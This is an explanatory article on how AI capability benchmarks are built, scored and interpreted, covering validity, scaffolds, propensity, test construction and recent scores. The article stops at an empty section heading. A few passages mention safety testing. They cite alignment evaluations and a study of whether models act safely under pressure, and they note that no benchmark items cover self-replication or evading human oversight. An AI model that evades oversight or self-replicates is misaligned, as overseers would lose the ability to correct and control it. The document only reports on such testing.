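# What AI capability benchmarks measure: knowledge, reasoning and autonomous task performance

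## What a capability benchmark is

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to find out what an AI model can do and to compare it with other models. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt (input from a person or another program). Benchmarks resemble school exams, and much of their vocabulary comes from the psychology of testing people. But a model can take the same test a thousand times overnight, it may have seen the questions during training, and it may lack other abilities one would expect in a person with the same score.

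*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks from academic conferences. In its account, every benchmark starts from an abstract ability that nobody can observe directly, which psychologists call the construct. A set of questions or tasks, called items, stands in for the construct, and a scoring rule turns the answers into a number. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are word problems, and an answer counts if it matches the stored one exactly. Construct validity is the extent to which the number is evidence about the ability, and it is harder to establish than the items and scoring rule are to create.

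### From one word problem to a percentage

Suppose an item reads: "A bakery bakes 150 rolls. It sells seven bags of six to a café and gives 12 loose rolls to its staff. How many bags of six can it fill with what is left?" The tester puts this question into a prompt template, which adds the same instructions to every item. Here the instructions ask for step-by-step working and a last line consisting of the word "Answer" and a number. The model writes that seven bags hold 42 rolls, that 150 − 42 − 12 = 96, and that 96 ÷ 6 = 16. Its last line is "Answer: 16".

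The grader, in this case a few lines of code, then takes the number from the last line and compares it with the stored answer, 16. The two match, so the item scores 1. A model that leaves out the staff arrives at 18 bags and scores 0. A model that does the sum correctly but ends with "that makes sixteen bags" also scores 0, because the code finds no digits. A model that reached 16 by luck would score 1, because this grader doesn't check the working.

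If 83 of 100 such answers match, the score is 83%. If four of the 17 misses were correct answers in the wrong format, the model solved 87 problems, but the score alone would not show this. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists this brittleness as a weakness of graders written in code, and speed, low cost and reproducibility as their strengths. Alternatively, people or a second language model can grade the answers, with the model following written criteria. Exact matching is still the most common method. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used it for at least part of the scoring, compared with 17.1% for model graders and 13.0% for human ratings.

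The template is a choice too. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI compared how several popular software packages present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found that they differed in wording and default settings. When Epoch reran one model under different prompts and settings, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though with so few questions that spread could be due to chance.

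The 83% could describe the model's performance on these 100 problems or its performance on school word problems in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Most readers want the second, which requires the 100 problems to be a fair sample of school word problems and has a larger margin of error.

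Readers also can't tell from a score of 83% whether the model did well without a human baseline, which is the score of people on the same items. The model looks mediocre if adults with pencil and paper average 95%, but impressive if they average 60%. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the Bean review included such a comparison. On longer tasks, the baseline may be the time people take instead of a percentage. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how METR, a research group in Berkeley, hired programmers and timed them on its tasks. They took about eight hours to speed up one piece of financial software.

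A suite is a group of benchmarks or task sets that testers run and report together. An evaluation is broader and can include benchmarks, attempts by people to break a system's safeguards, or studies of how much better people do a job with the system's help. Usage varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and notes that others call this a benchmark.

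### Knowledge, reasoning and autonomous work

Capability benchmarks for language models fall roughly into three families. Knowledge tests cover facts and concepts. The best known, MMLU, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law. Reasoning tests, such as GSM8K, require little specialist knowledge but several steps that build on each other, so one mistake makes the answer wrong. In tests of autonomous work, the model gets a goal, some tools and an environment to use them in, and its score usually depends on the end result. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the model must fix reported bugs in real Python software. A fix passes only if the tests that failed before now succeed and the tests that passed before still do.

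These labels describe what a benchmark emphasizes, but a single task can require several abilities. Even the bakery problem takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and Bean and colleagues point out that in common-sense questions it is difficult to separate reasoning from what the model already knows. Anthropic gives the example of repairing a login system that accepts blank passwords. The model has to know how login code normally works, infer which check is failing, and then find the file, edit it and run the tests while keeping track of what it has done. A failure at any of these points gives the same score of zero. One remedy in the Bean review is to test the required knowledge separately and adjust the reasoning score for it, so that a model that lacked a fact isn't mistaken for one that couldn't reason.

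### The model and its scaffold

A language model by itself only produces text, so it can't open a file. To work through the login repair, it needs software around it, called a scaffold or harness, that presents the goal, carries out the actions the model proposes, feeds back the results and eventually stops the process. The model and harness together make an agent. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M, and assigns to the harness everything from choosing what goes into each prompt to retries, memory, permissions and budgets. If the harness cuts long files short and the faulty line is in the missing part, the agent may fail an item that the model could have solved. The paper combined four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, and the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and with the benchmark.

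The scaffold can have a large effect on scores. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which covers another set of programming tasks, reports a case where the higher-scoring model changed with the scaffold. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version, scored 37.4% in a plain command-line scaffold and 52.1% in OpenAI's Codex, while mini, the next size up, scored 38.3% and 50.7%. The gaps between the two models are small enough that they may well be noise, but a league table would still rank the models by them.

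Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They note that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro in one standard scaffold (41.0% to 45.9%), while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it moved to Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold. The comparison somewhat favors their argument, because models chosen from the top of a table will have similar scores, though the paper limits its claim to models of comparable ability.

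*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found more mixed results. It estimated how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, and the estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, with very wide uncertainty, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which has agents reproduce published research. It advises people who want to judge a model to run it in several scaffolds, and people about to deploy a particular model and scaffold to test that pair and treat the scaffold as part of the product.

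### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but rarely do so. Propensity also affects how well a model performs ordinary tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, so it makes poor allocations even though it could find the best one.

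They give the difference a mathematical form. In item response theory, a statistical method from human testing, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The number a sets how steeply the curve climbs. At θ = b the chance is one half, and more ability never lowers it. With a propensity, too much can do as much harm as too little. If θ now measures the strength of a tendency, success requires it to lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the model becomes a rising curve times a falling one:

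P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here A scales the peak to 1. Suppose an agent that prefers red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even the slightest preference for red makes it fail the item. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The agent's ability to tell which sum is larger hardly affects the result. As u goes to infinity, the falling curve no longer has any effect and the formula reduces to the capability formula.

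Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then pushed models from six families towards different tendencies and measured the shift. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity together with capability predicted better than either alone. They deliberately wrote easy questions so that lack of ability would not affect the results. Ordinary benchmarks don't separate propensity from ability so cleanly. A model that refuses a chemistry question on safety grounds gets the same zero as one that doesn't know the answer.

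Safety researchers have for some time separated what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), from Google DeepMind and eleven other institutions, distinguished tests for dangerous capabilities from "alignment evaluations", which assess whether a model is inclined to use those capabilities for harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) later found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to how safely it tended to act under pressure.

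### How benchmarks took hold

Machine-learning benchmarks date from the late 1950s but became established in the 1980s. In 1986 the US defence research agency DARPA funded a speech-recognition programme in which NIST prepared shared recordings and all systems were given the same test. The programme's products included TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 sentences recorded from 630 speakers. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, credit the programme with restarting funding at a time when sponsors distrusted AI researchers' promises. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a nearly opposite account, in which poor results on a 1987 speech test helped bring on an AI winter. The 2021 account relies on the recollections of people in the field and says that funding had already stopped before the programme began.

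The ImageNet competition, held yearly from 2010 to 2017, tested image recognition. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network won by such a wide margin that much of the field turned to neural networks. Broad exams for language models followed with MMLU in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it that year, compared with 25% for random guessing. By 2025 scores had reached about 90% and fewer companies were quoting them, a state known as saturation. Agent tasks became common from about 2023, when SWE-bench appeared.

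In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test data away, but they put it on the internet. He argues that benchmarks worked anyway, at least for image recognition, because models ranked in largely the same order on different datasets even though their accuracies changed.

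### Who runs the tests

Developers run the most tests, many of them privately. Anthropic describes hard task sets with a low pass rate, which give its engineers something to improve on, and easier sets that should stay near 100%, where a drop signals that a change has broken something. Developers also publish scores when they release a model, and Hardt notes that chief executives have recited them to shareholders.

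Independent testers such as Epoch AI, METR and the Center for AI Safety check the scores developers report or produce their own. Their results can be higher or lower than the developer's. On SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety measured 54.7% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, below the 57.7% OpenAI had reported, and 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

Governments have become involved more recently. The International Network, whose members include Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States, has a guide meant to help outside testers test models properly. In the United States, a centre within NIST does this work. Its draft guidance, introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), is meant for buyers of AI systems as well as testers. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have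 not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

People use benchmark scores to answer different questions. A researcher may want to know whether a new training method helped, while a firm may want to know whether it can hand some of its accounting work to an AI system. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adds regulators who must judge whether a system is safe to release, and notes that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act already rely on benchmarks.

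## The steps from a test score to a claim about ability

Regulators who read that a model scored 85% on a mathematics test usually want to know whether the model can do mathematics, not how it did on that particular test. The score shows this only if several other things are also true. Psychologists had the same problem long before language models existed, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) still relies on what two of them, Cronbach and Meehl, wrote about construct validity in 1955.

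The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to the paper, the claim that this model can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is a fairly short step from that result. Olympiad problems rarely require linear algebra, so even this step needs some support. The claim that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a much longer step, because such reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. Longer steps need more evidence. A tester can check the textbook claim directly by giving the model the questions, but no such check exists for "mathematical reasoning".

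Reliability is how consistent a score stays across repeated measurements. A bathroom scale that shows two kilos too many every morning is reliable but wrong. A grader that looks for digits will similarly mark the correct answer "sixteen bags" wrong on every run. More items and more runs reduce random error, but not systematic errors like these. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) describes low validity as this kind of systematic error. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) gives the example of a test in which a language model plays the customer whom an AI agent has to serve. Several graders may agree perfectly on how well the agent did, but if the simulated customer doesn't behave like a real one, their agreement doesn't show how well the agent would serve real customers.

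### Four kinds of evidence

Content validity means that the items cover the whole ability. A benchmark of tool use lacks it if, for ease of automatic grading, it tests only calls to other programs. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that sorted them by the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. The tendency to invent facts accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, while no questions dealt with self-replication or evading human oversight.

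Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance outside the test. A benchmark of medical licensing questions has predictive validity if models with higher scores are also more useful to doctors. There is little evidence on how well benchmark scores predict performance in real work.

Convergent and discriminant validity concern how scores on different tests correlate. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains them with MATH, a set of competition problems, and the far harder FrontierMath. Convergent validity means that if both tests measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. Discriminant validity requires MATH scores to correlate more strongly with FrontierMath scores than with scores on, say, a geography quiz. Otherwise both tests may measure little more than a general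 ability to do well on benchmarks.

Benchmarks show good convergence, since tests of the same ability rank models in similar orders, but rather poor discrimination, since tests of different abilities agree almost as closely. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories.

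### Six premises

To get from "model M scored 85% on test T" to "M can do A", one has to accept all of the following:

1. The items and the grading are sound.
2. M's success does not come from having seen the items, or close copies of them, in training.
3. The testers had M at its best, with suitable prompts, tools and budget.
4. The score is precise and stable, so a repeat would give about the same result.
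5. The items represent A.
6. The performance carries over outside the test.

How much each premise matters depends on the conclusion. Premise 3 matters most for the conclusion that M *cannot* do A. A model that scores 20% with bad prompts might do much better with good ones, whereas a model that scores 85% despite bad prompts can evidently do the items. Leaked questions matter more for the conclusion that M can do A, because memorized answers can raise a score but will rarely lower it. A poor result on a leaked test is therefore still informative.

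Small doubts about each premise can also add up to a weak argument. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would be true only 53% of the time. Caban makes a similar calculation for agent tests with three stages: creating the tasks, simulating the users and judging the results. Losing 30%, 20% and 25% of the validity at these stages would leave 42% of it. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it is hard to say what losing 30% of a test's validity would mean in practice.

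Later sections examine the other premises. The rest of this one is about premise 5, that the items represent the ability.

### How benchmark creators define what they test

Judging whether the items represent an ability requires knowing what the ability includes. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels: a loose background idea, such as "reasoning"; an explicit definition; a test built to fit the definition; and the measurements. In their view, AI researchers tend to go straight from the loose idea to the test.

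The review by Bean and colleagues shows how often this happens, at least in academic work. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut these to 522. In a check on 50 papers, it had missed one of the nine that belonged in the review. Finally, 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

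Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of the construct they were meant to measure, but about half of the constructs had contested definitions. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some evidence of validity was given for 53.4%, and only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed on 68% of the answers on average, a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its construct, which is barely better than chance (kappa 0.07). They agreed 32% of the time on how realistic the tasks were, a question with more possible answers (kappa 0.15). This disagreement is a weakness of the review, but it may also be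 evidence about the papers. If two experts can't agree on whether a paper contains a definition, the definition is probably not very clear.

The review also relies on what benchmark creators reported, so it doesn't establish whether their benchmarks work. A test may be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. The figures can also overstate how much validation was done. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of the papers compared results with a more realistic setting, but most of these were counted because the coders considered the benchmark itself realistic, and only 23 papers made an actual comparison.

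However, the coders judged the papers' claims consistent with their own definitions in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18. Benchmark creators seem fairly careful about what they conclude, so much of the exaggeration may come later, when other people quote the scores.

### Do word problems test reasoning?

"Reasoning" was the most common construct in the review, and it is hard to define. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school word problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They have doubts about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because a wrong answer may come from poor reading or arithmetic instead.

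In a larger version of the earlier bakery problem, a chain of bakeries bakes 918,276 rolls, sells 87,419 bags of six, gives 13,548 loose rolls to its staff and packs the rest into bags of six. The steps are the same, and the answer is 63,369 bags. A model that chooses the right steps but makes a mistake in the multiplication has reasoned just as well as it did with the small numbers. Whether it should lose the point depends on what the test is for. A test of working out which steps to take should supply a calculator, as GSM8K's creators did for their own model, while a test of keeping a company's accounts should include large numbers.

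When a benchmark reuses a human exam, people with other purposes have already chosen the questions. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. Bean and colleagues point out that scores on such questions would not predict performance with larger numbers, which language models handled badly. A model that can run code now has little trouble with multiplication, but the exam still covers only mathematics suited to working by hand. In 27.0% of the benchmarks reviewed, the creators chose items at least partly because they were easily available.

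Such gaps matter less with people. Someone who can solve competition problems can almost certainly multiply six-digit numbers given enough paper, so examiners don't need to check. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that a test that is valid for humans may not be valid for AI systems, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a model. A score can also reflect something other than reasoning. Kearns mentions studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically.

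One remedy is to rate every item for what it demands. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) does this with 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more and has written guidance with examples. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

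A model's ability on a scale is then the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike the percentage of correct answers, this estimate is meant not to depend on the mix of items. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, answered 62% of the items that mainly demanded knowledge of natural science, and its ability was estimated at 4.3. If someone repeated the level-5 items 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its chance of success at each level would not change.

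The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to compare what 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with what they did measure. The highest overlap was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine of the benchmarks had no overlap, including one named "Reasoning". These results depend on the choice of scales and on a language model's ratings. But the scales make the question of whether AI can reason easier to answer. The team concludes that it can up to a point, and that the point differs from model to model.

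### Estimating abilities from many benchmarks

Instead of rating items, Kearns looks for patterns in the scores of many models. The starting point is the factor model that psychologists use for intelligence and personality tests:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on all the tests, and f is a shorter list of its unobserved abilities. The weights in L show how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e contains errors specific to each test, such as those caused by an awkward answer format. A program searches for the abilities and weights that best account for the scores.

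Language models differ from people in having a known size, and larger ones do better at almost everything. A factor analysis can therefore find a large "general ability" that is mostly size. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac had found a factor that explained 65.6% of the variation in scores on a public leaderboard, and named it Artificial General Ability. Kearns suspected that it was largely a stand-in for size and added size to the equations:

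f = w log n + ε

Here n is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The weights w show how fast each ability grows with size, and ε is how far a model's ability is above or below the level predicted from its size. Suppose two models have seven billion parameters each, and one is better at keeping track of objects that people swap. If it is also better at other tracking tasks, the method estimates that it has more of a shared ability. If it is better only at that one task, the method counts the difference as error, e.

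Kearns also converts the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve and allow for guessing. On questions with two options, for example, a score of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The complete method is called the structured capabilities model.

Kearns applied the structured model to 4,395 openly available models and 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language questions. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, whereas in the structured model three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The largest factor covered simple counting and parsing. The second covered logical deduction, sarcasm and common-sense judgments about causes. The smallest covered tasks in which a model must track a series of changes, and mainly the largest models did well on these. The tasks that people call reasoning were therefore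 spread over at least two factors, although Kearns interpreted the groups only after seeing them.

The S-shaped curve seems to be the main reason the dominant factor disappeared. Kearns credits the inclusion of size, but in the thesis's own comparison, a version with the curve and without size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). Adding size did improve two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity.

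Kearns also ran a more practical test, leaving out each group of tasks in turn and using abilities estimated from the others to predict the top fifth of its scores. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, and the error was lower than theirs for all 19 groups. A rival method that makes no allowance for measurement error averaged 1.47, a much smaller difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from a single group of tasks, which involve working out when events happened.

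The ADeLe Team's more basic objection is that factor analysis can only find abilities on which the models in the sample differ. If all of them write grammatical English, no factor for grammar will appear, however important grammar is. The factors may also change when new models are added. Kearns's sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Ilić and Gignac had kept only 591 of the 3,862 models on an earlier version of the leaderboard, partly to remove redundant ones. Kearns's tasks were all multiple-choice, and the leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025, so the three factors may not describe the agents of late 2026.

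### Ranking models with an imperfect test

*The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack evidence of construct validity. But a researcher choosing between two training methods may only need to know which is better, and an imperfect test is often enough for that. If a flaw lowers every model's score by the same number of points, the ranking doesn't change. Salaudeen and colleagues note that methods which raise scores on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks as well, and that Olympiad problems can support modest claims even if they can't establish "reasoning". The correlations Epoch AI found between benchmarks also support using imperfect tests for comparison, and are its reason for combining many benchmarks into a single index. This overlap makes a test's ranking useful for more purposes, although it also makes it difficult to say which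 ability the test measures.

Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations between tests. The rankings are less dependable for models released within the same few months, which are usually the ones people have to choose between, because their order varies more from test to test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general dimension accounted for about half the variation in scores. A second pattern, which was only borderline significant, separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were relatively good at tasks that require using a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The general dimension could reflect a single underlying ability, or it could exist because developers work on all the skills their customers want at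 the same time. If the second explanation is right, a high rank on existing tests is weak evidence of how well a model will do on a task that no developer has worked on. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a hospital to use.

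## How tests of knowledge and reasoning are built

Whether the questions on a test represent an ability depends on who wrote them, who checked them and which ones the creators threw out. For most tests of knowledge and reasoning, experts write the questions, other people check them, and existing models sometimes try them first. The creators also choose the answer format and usually keep some questions private, which also affects what the final score means.

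### Writing, filtering and checking

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. A prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500. Every question needed a short answer that experts in the subject would accept and that a quick internet search would not turn up. One question is how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organizers banned open-ended questions, so the exam leaves out much of what experts do, such as deciding which of two experiments to try first.

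Before human review, the organizers tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. A multiple-choice question passed only if the models did worse, on average, than random guessing. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

This filter makes a test especially hard for the models used in it. Suppose models X and Y can each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the creators keep only the 400 that X misses, so X scores zero. If Y's successes are unrelated to X's, Y answers about 240 of the 400, or 60%, even though the two models are equally able. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so the gap would be smaller, but X would still be at a disadvantage.

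X's score probably won't stay at exactly zero, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If X answers a question correctly 30% of the time, the question has a 70% chance of staying in the exam after one try. Phan and colleagues attribute the first scores on the finished exam, of 2.7% to 13.4%, to this kind of variation, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Such scores also don't show how far models are behind experts, because the creators had removed the questions on which the models did well. The filter also keeps questions whose stored answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

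Reviewers with graduate degrees then worked through the surviving questions in two rounds, first helping the contributors improve them and then choosing the final set. For GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the checkers also had to answer the questions, which produced a human baseline. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they later identified. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending an average of over 30 minutes per question.

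Most testers now use only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, it contains the questions that the expert validators got right and at most one of three non-experts got right. The validators therefore have a perfect score on Diamond by construction, even if they guessed some answers. Other experts would probably also score higher on Diamond than on the full set of 448 questions, because Diamond's questions were chosen partly because experts got them right. Comparing a model's 95% on Diamond with the experts' 65% on the full set is therefore misleading.

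### Answer formats and private questions

Random guessing on four-option questions gives an average score of 25%. If GPQA's non-experts, who scored 34%, guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 12% of the answers, since (34 − 25) ÷ 75 = 0.12. The same calculation gives 19% for GPT-4, which scored 39% when GPQA came out. Epoch AI reports that models can score below the guessing rate if they don't put their answers in the required form.

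About three quarters of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam require a short written answer. A small OpenAI model, o3-mini, checks whether the answer matches the stored one, so equivalent forms such as 0.5 and ½ both count. The tested models also had to give their confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%. A well-calibrated model is right on half of the answers it gives with 50% confidence. The first models tested were poorly calibrated, with typical gaps of 73 to 89 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The accuracy score does not measure calibration, because a confident wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both get zero.

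FrontierMath, a set of 338 mathematics problems, has a stricter format. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the model can reason at length and run code, then submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct guess is very unlikely, but a model can still reach the right answer through a flawed argument. The format also limits the set to problems whose answers a program can compare with the correct ones, whereas mathematicians spend much of their time on proofs.

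Benchmark creators keep questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Only 12 FrontierMath problems are public, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that OpenAI verbally agreed not to train on the problems. The hardest tier originally had 48 private problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of them and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. There is therefore no sign that OpenAI's access helped, though eight problems are too few to be sure.

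Benchmarks with private problems and graders are harder for outsiders to check. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) criticizes them because other researchers can't reproduce the results.

### Scores from MMLU to ARC-AGI

MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam from 2020, is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on it, not far above guessing, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Lee notes that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so the differences between them could be noise.

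The table covers four benchmarks that are harder than MMLU or are a different kind of test. The recent scores come from Vals AI, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and ARC Prize's *Results*. The early ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Benchmark | Items | Grader | Human baseline | Early scores | Top score listed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
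| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Code matches one letter of four | On all 448 GPQA questions: experts 65%, non-experts 34% | 39% (GPT-4) | 95.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | A model compares answers | No overall figure | 2.7% to 13.4% | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 (originally 50) | Code checks the answer | Time only: hours to days per problem | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) |
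| ARC-AGI-3 | 135 games | Number of moves compared with people's | At least two of ten people finished each game | 0.1% to 0.5% | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

Only GPQA has a human baseline expressed as a percentage. Humanity's Last Exam ranges from Biblical Hebrew syllables to abstract algebra, so a single person's score on it would not be very informative. Phan and colleagues expected a high score to show that a model performs at expert level on questions with definite answers, but not that it can do research by itself.

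FrontierMath shows how quickly a difficult test can become easy. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says the first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, while the fourth is research-level mathematics. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on the other three tiers. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, leaving about one problem unsolved.

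ARC-AGI is intended to require as little knowledge as possible. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle in the first version and about five minutes in the second, which is harder. The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the first version. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

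*ARC-AGI-3* argues that practice on huge numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps computer-generated, contributed to such gains. While working on a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC-AGI uses these numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC-AGI.

The third version therefore uses small computer games with unfamiliar rules, and the private games differ deliberately from the 25 public ones. The player gets no instructions and must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score on each level depends on how many moves the model makes (a) compared with the human baseline (h):

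level score = (h/a)²

The score for each level squares the ratio of human moves to model moves, with an upper limit for models that need fewer moves than people. A model that takes twice as many moves as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A low score therefore doesn't translate directly into a share of games won, but the first models did achieve almost nothing. Later levels count more than earlier ones, so the first level of a five-level game contributes only a fifteenth of the score. A model that finished just the first level of every game, with three and a half times as many moves as people, would get about 0.5%, which was the best result in March 2026.

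When the foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline, h, is roughly the median among those who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had predicted that even a winning model would need many more moves than a person. The 99.9% score depended on a scaffold that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. With the standard scaffold, which preserved only the model's own notes, the highest score was 62.7%. ARC Prize calls the result a step towards generalization, but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test.

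### Fifty unpublished physics problems

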